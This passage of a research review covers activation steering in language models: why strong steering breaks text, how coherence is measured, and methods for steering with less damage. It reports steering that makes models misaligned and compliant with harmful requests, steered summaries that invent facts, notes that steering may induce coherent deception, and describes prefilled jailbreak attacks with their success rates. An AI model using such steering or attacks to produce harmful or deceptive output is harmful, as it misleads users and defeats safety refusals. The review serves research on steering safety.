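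Coherence can fall abruptly. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and built a vector from the resulting change in its hidden states. They added this vector to the first 16 layers of the original model and gave the steered model 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini scored the answers for coherence, and the researchers counted those above 50 as coherent.

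| Strength | Coherent answers | Average coherence | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 | 26 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

One output at a strength of 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. The strength at which text breaks down depends on which layers the vector is added to. When Cao and colleagues added it at a strength of 3 to four middle layers instead, 105 answers were both coherent and harmful, so at least that many were coherent.

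### Why large additions break the text

The usual explanation, given in *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), is that the model never encountered hidden states like those steering can produce during its training. Each layer learned to process the outputs of the layers below it, and training did not determine what it should do with a hidden state far outside the range of those outputs.

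Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale each hidden state to a standard length before the attention and MLP components use it, so adding a steering vector can shrink the original content. As a simplified example, suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the hidden state and c times as long. After rescaling, the original content has 1/√(1 + c²) of its former length, which is 71 per cent at c = 1, 32 per cent at c = 3 and 20 per cent at c = 5.

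Steering also makes the hidden states of different tokens more alike. If two hidden states are perpendicular and equal in length, adding the same vector to both raises their cosine from 0 to c²/(1 + c²), which is 0.5 at c = 1, 0.9 at c = 3 and 0.96 at c = 5. Later layers then receive almost the same input at every position, which may be one reason heavily steered models repeat a single word. These numbers are only illustrative, because real hidden states are not perpendicular and later layers can undo some of the change.

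Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found signs of both the disruption and the recovery. They compared a steered model's hidden states with those of the same model prompted to show the trait. At the layer where they added a single vector, the steered states were further from the prompted ones than unsteered states were, but in later layers the steered states were closer. Prompting also affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas a fixed vector changes every token equally.

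The direction of steering also affects how easily it damages text. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. In both models and for every persona, amplifying the trait broke the text more sharply, and at lower strengths, than suppressing it did. This fits the explanation from training, because suppressing an extreme persona moves the model back towards its usual replies. Moderate steering may still induce deception without breaking the text, since Luikham's induced fabrications stayed coherent.

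### What each measure catches and misses

Steered text can become false while it still reads well. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters as they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the target attribute, then became repetitive at higher steering strengths. In one example, a small Llama model summarised an article about Finnair. Without steering, it wrote that the airline had backtracked after criticism of its claim not to fly over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment, it wrote that Finnair had won praise for reassuring passengers.

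Braun and colleagues checked their automatic measures by having GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each steering strength. Positive strengths steer towards simpler language and negative strengths towards more complex language. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
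| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The last column is the share of distinct word pairs, one part of PPLM's diversity score. It drops sharply when a model starts repeating itself. But at a strength of 0.5 it fell from 0.93 to 0.88 with no loss of fluency according to the judge, probably because simple language reuses a small vocabulary. It can also stay high when text is damaged, since a string of random words would score a perfect 1, and so could a fluent summary full of invented details.

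Perplexity has the opposite weakness, because text stuck in a loop is predictable and so scores well. Researchers also use the word for two different tests. Izawa and colleagues measured how well the unsteered model predicted the steered text, whereas Luikham measured how well the steered model predicted Wikipedia. The second test can wrongly indicate damage, as it did for one of Luikham's vectors. In Izawa and colleagues' tests, Qwen's perplexity worsened about equally whether they steered toward or away from a trait, although coherence collapsed much sooner when they steered toward it. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, but not exactly.

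Knowledge tests can miss the collapse. For every persona except hallucination, accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than half a per cent, even at strengths where the text had disintegrated. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so errors cannot accumulate. A model also computes its first reply token from the last token of the prompt, so if Izawa and colleagues steered only the reply, as they did in the persona tests, they may have applied the vector too late to affect the letter at all. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow checkable instructions about things like format, fell only after coherence had collapsed.

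Steering can also lower a benchmark score while replies stay coherent, as happened with Llama's MMLU score when Herbster and colleagues applied fixed honesty steering to both the prompt and the reply. Researchers therefore need to test both coherence and benchmark performance.

Judge models come closest to a reader's impression, but their scores depend on what the researchers ask them to assess. Cao and colleagues' coherence score measures whether an answer makes sense as a response to the question, regardless of whether it is true or safe. Izawa and colleagues' score also measures the absence of hallucinations, so steering a model towards hallucination lowers it by definition. In a study of deception, a judge using Izawa and colleagues' rubric might give a convincing lie a low score, as if it were broken text. Judges can also score damaged text too highly, as Luikham's did, and Bas and Novak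 warn that a judge may score a caricature of a trait above a subtle, realistic version.

These measures are usually applied to one reply at a time, so a model that gives the same well-written answer in every turn of a conversation can pass them. Herbster and colleagues found this repetition under fixed steering by counting reused phrases, but few others seem to have looked for it. Stickland and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups, but GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers and does not count repeated phrases.

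### When broken text looks like a changed attribute

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the number of coherent harmful answers rose from 1 at a steering strength of 1 to 117 at 2.5, then fell to 40 at 3 and zero at 5. The fall does not show that stronger steering made the model safe again, because the number of coherent answers was also falling. At a strength of 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were harmful, or 63 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent at a strength of 1. The 63 per cent is not a fair estimate for all the requests, because the ones that still got coherent answers may be unusual. It is best to report how many answers were coherent, how many had the attribute, and how many had both.

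Some scoring rules almost guarantee that incoherent text will be mistaken for safe text. Stickland and colleagues instructed their judge of harmful content, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to treat nonsense as completely unproblematic. That is reasonable for a test of harm, but a model that produced only random characters would score as perfectly safe. They avoided this mistake by also reporting MT-Bench scores.

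Collapse can also make text appear to have the target attribute. Braun and colleagues could not get fluent toxic summaries from steering alone, and at high strengths the models often produced loops of toxic words. For the one-billion-parameter Llama at a strength of 2, one toxicity classifier gave an average score of 0.27 and another gave 0.04. At weaker settings, both scores were close to zero. The classifiers were trained on ordinary text, so neither is reliable on text like this.

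### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A method can look more powerful only because the researchers ran it at a strength that did more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this by comparing methods at the same level of coherence. For each method, they run a binary search on the coefficient, raising it if the replies are more coherent than the target and lowering it otherwise. They then interpolate the trait score between the two settings whose coherence is just above and just below the target. Shin and colleagues similarly matched token reweighting methods on grammar before comparing their accuracy.

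The comparison covers three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It uses two targets, a coherence score of 80 and the coherence that the model reaches when a prompt asks for the trait. Besides fixed vectors, it includes a method that varies the strength from token to token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The software learns w, b and v by making the steered hidden states resemble those of a model given the prompt. The table gives average trait scores.

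| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence of prompting | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, difference of means | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector, trained on prompted replies | 88.4 | 44.0 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
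| Prompt | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

On Qwen, the difference of means beats the trained fixed vector at a coherence target of 80 but clearly loses to it at the higher target, so a ranking at one level of coherence may not hold at another. Single-layer vectors also look much less successful at the higher target, where they score well below a simple prompt.

An average of 80 could still mean either that every reply is slightly muddled or that four in five are perfect and the fifth is gibberish. Counting the replies that score above a threshold, as Cao and colleagues do, would distinguish these cases.

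### Training a model to tolerate steering

The simplest remedy is to steer less and add a prompt. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Braun and colleagues found that a prompt combined with steering at a strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment of summaries about as much as steering alone at 1.5. They also tried not steering tokens that already showed the attribute strongly, which reduced the damage but weakened control, much as threshold-based steering did on Qwen.

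Stickland and colleagues instead changed the model. Their method, KL-then-steer, starts with a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary questions. At most steps, the software adds a random steering vector v to the hidden states, and training minimises

average over v of KL(steered model ‖ original model)

The training vectors come from contrasting sentences about unpleasant concepts, such as crime or anger, with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. The divergence is the only training objective, with no reward term, so the model learns to answer ordinary questions as if it had not been steered.

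Stickland and colleagues found that the vectors still worked on attacks designed to elicit harmful answers, and they attribute this to such prompts looking unlike the training questions. The test below used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and a vector that promotes refusal. In a prefilled attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it.

| Model | Steering strength | Successful prefilled attacks | MT-Bench score |
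|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | 0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At equal effect, the training recovered 0.50 of the 1.86 points that steering had cost, or about a quarter. At a strength of 0.5 it recovered most of the loss (6.43 against 6.05), but steering at that strength stopped few of these attacks in either model. (The abstract also credits a combination with preference training with preventing 44 per cent of jailbreaks. In the main table, the success rate of those attacks falls from 20.3 to 13.5 per cent, which is a third.)

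The same trained model responded better to a vector against sycophancy. When a user suggested an answer to a TruthfulQA question, the trained model chose that answer less often than the original model steered at the same strength, and it was right more often. The training's reliance on unusual prompts is a weakness for honesty in general, because a question that tempts a salesperson to lie can look quite ordinary. The training might then teach the model to ignore the honesty vector where it is needed.

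Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, applies a similar limit when building the steering vector from sparse-autoencoder features. The method rejects any feature that would move the pattern of active features too far from that of a reference set of text. On a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to ask a particular kind of question, the method beat an earlier feature-based method for six of seven kinds, with a minimum score required for fluency and format. Morise did not test how much of the improvement came from the limit.

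### Gradients through a small classifier

K-Steering, by Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, is a direct descendant of PPLM. A small nonlinear classifier reads hidden states at one layer and gives each of several attributes a score. The software then changes the hidden states by following the classifier's gradient:

h ← h − αγᵏ · ∇L(h), where L = average score of unwanted attributes − average score of wanted ones

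Here k counts the steps from zero, and γ shrinks each step relative to the one before. Unlike PPLM, K-Steering edits the same hidden states that its classifier takes as input, so the gradient passes only through the small classifier. The classifier is nonlinear, so the direction of each step still depends on the text.

Oozeer and colleagues steered three models with three to seven billion parameters towards up to three tones or debating styles at once. They used binary search to find the largest steering strength for each method at which GPT-4o mini still judged the text coherent. At those strengths, K-Steering scored higher than difference-of-means vectors and another method in every comparison except one tie. Taking several small steps worked well, but taking several large ones degraded the text, as in PPLM.

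The evidence for better control is weaker than it looks. The scores came from a classifier on the model's last layer, which had the same design as the classifier used for steering but was trained on separate data. When a language model judged the text in 15 selected cases, its judgement matched the classifier's in 10. Random guessing would match at least that often about 15 per cent of the time. The result is more worrying because Oozeer and colleagues had picked the cases where the classifier measured the largest differences.

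### Steering only a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues explain the damage differently. The hidden state carries everything the lower layers have computed, so a vector taken from it may contain traces of unrelated information, which steering then amplifies. To avoid this, they intervene where the persona first appears.

Izawa and colleagues found this place by computing difference-of-means vectors at every layer. The direction changed sharply at one attention layer and hardly changed afterwards. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product between its own contribution to the persona and the whole layer's contribution. The same three heads stood out for all six personas in Qwen, and another three did in Llama. When they set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, a model prompted to play a persona largely stopped doing so, while its coherence and MMLU scores held steady.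 Zeroing random heads did not have this effect.

To compare places to steer, they averaged the highest trait scores each one allowed at coherence levels of 80 and above. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. When they made Qwen humorous, for example, steering the heads gave an average of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual intervention on the hidden state.

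The three exceptions on Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the hidden state just after the attention layer worked best. For hallucination, this reached 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the heads. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour involves more of the network than style does. If so, deception may also be harder to confine to a few heads than humour. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

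### Changes in other behaviours

A vector built for one behaviour may also change another, even when the text stays coherent. *SteeringSafety* (2025) is a benchmark for this problem, which its developers call entanglement. It measures how well an intervention changes its target and then tests the model from nine safety perspectives, including refusal, hallucination and bias. Braun and colleagues found little entanglement among the properties of their summaries, except that steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. Steering the sentiment did not affect toxicity.

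Entanglement can make a vector change other behavior more than the trait it targets. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines a technique that applies a trait's persona vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the trait from the training data. In all three models tested, the hallucination vector had a larger effect on how often the model complied with harmful requests than on hallucination. This side effect was welcome because attacks succeeded less often. The vector may have partly reversed damage from fine-tuning, since training on the hallucination data seemed to weaken refusal by itself. Neither the trait score nor tests of general ability would have revealed the change.

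Steering can also make a model comply with harmful requests as a side effect. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models with vectors for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. With one kind of vector, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with 42.5 per cent of harmful requests from held-out datasets. The researchers then replaced the MLP at the steered layer with one trained to respond to steering on the target behaviour, preserve other behaviours, and act like the original MLP when steering is off. After they fitted the steering vector to the modified model, the compliance rate fell to 14.4 per cent. On the 12-billion-parameter version, it fell from 35.0 to 12.9 per cent.
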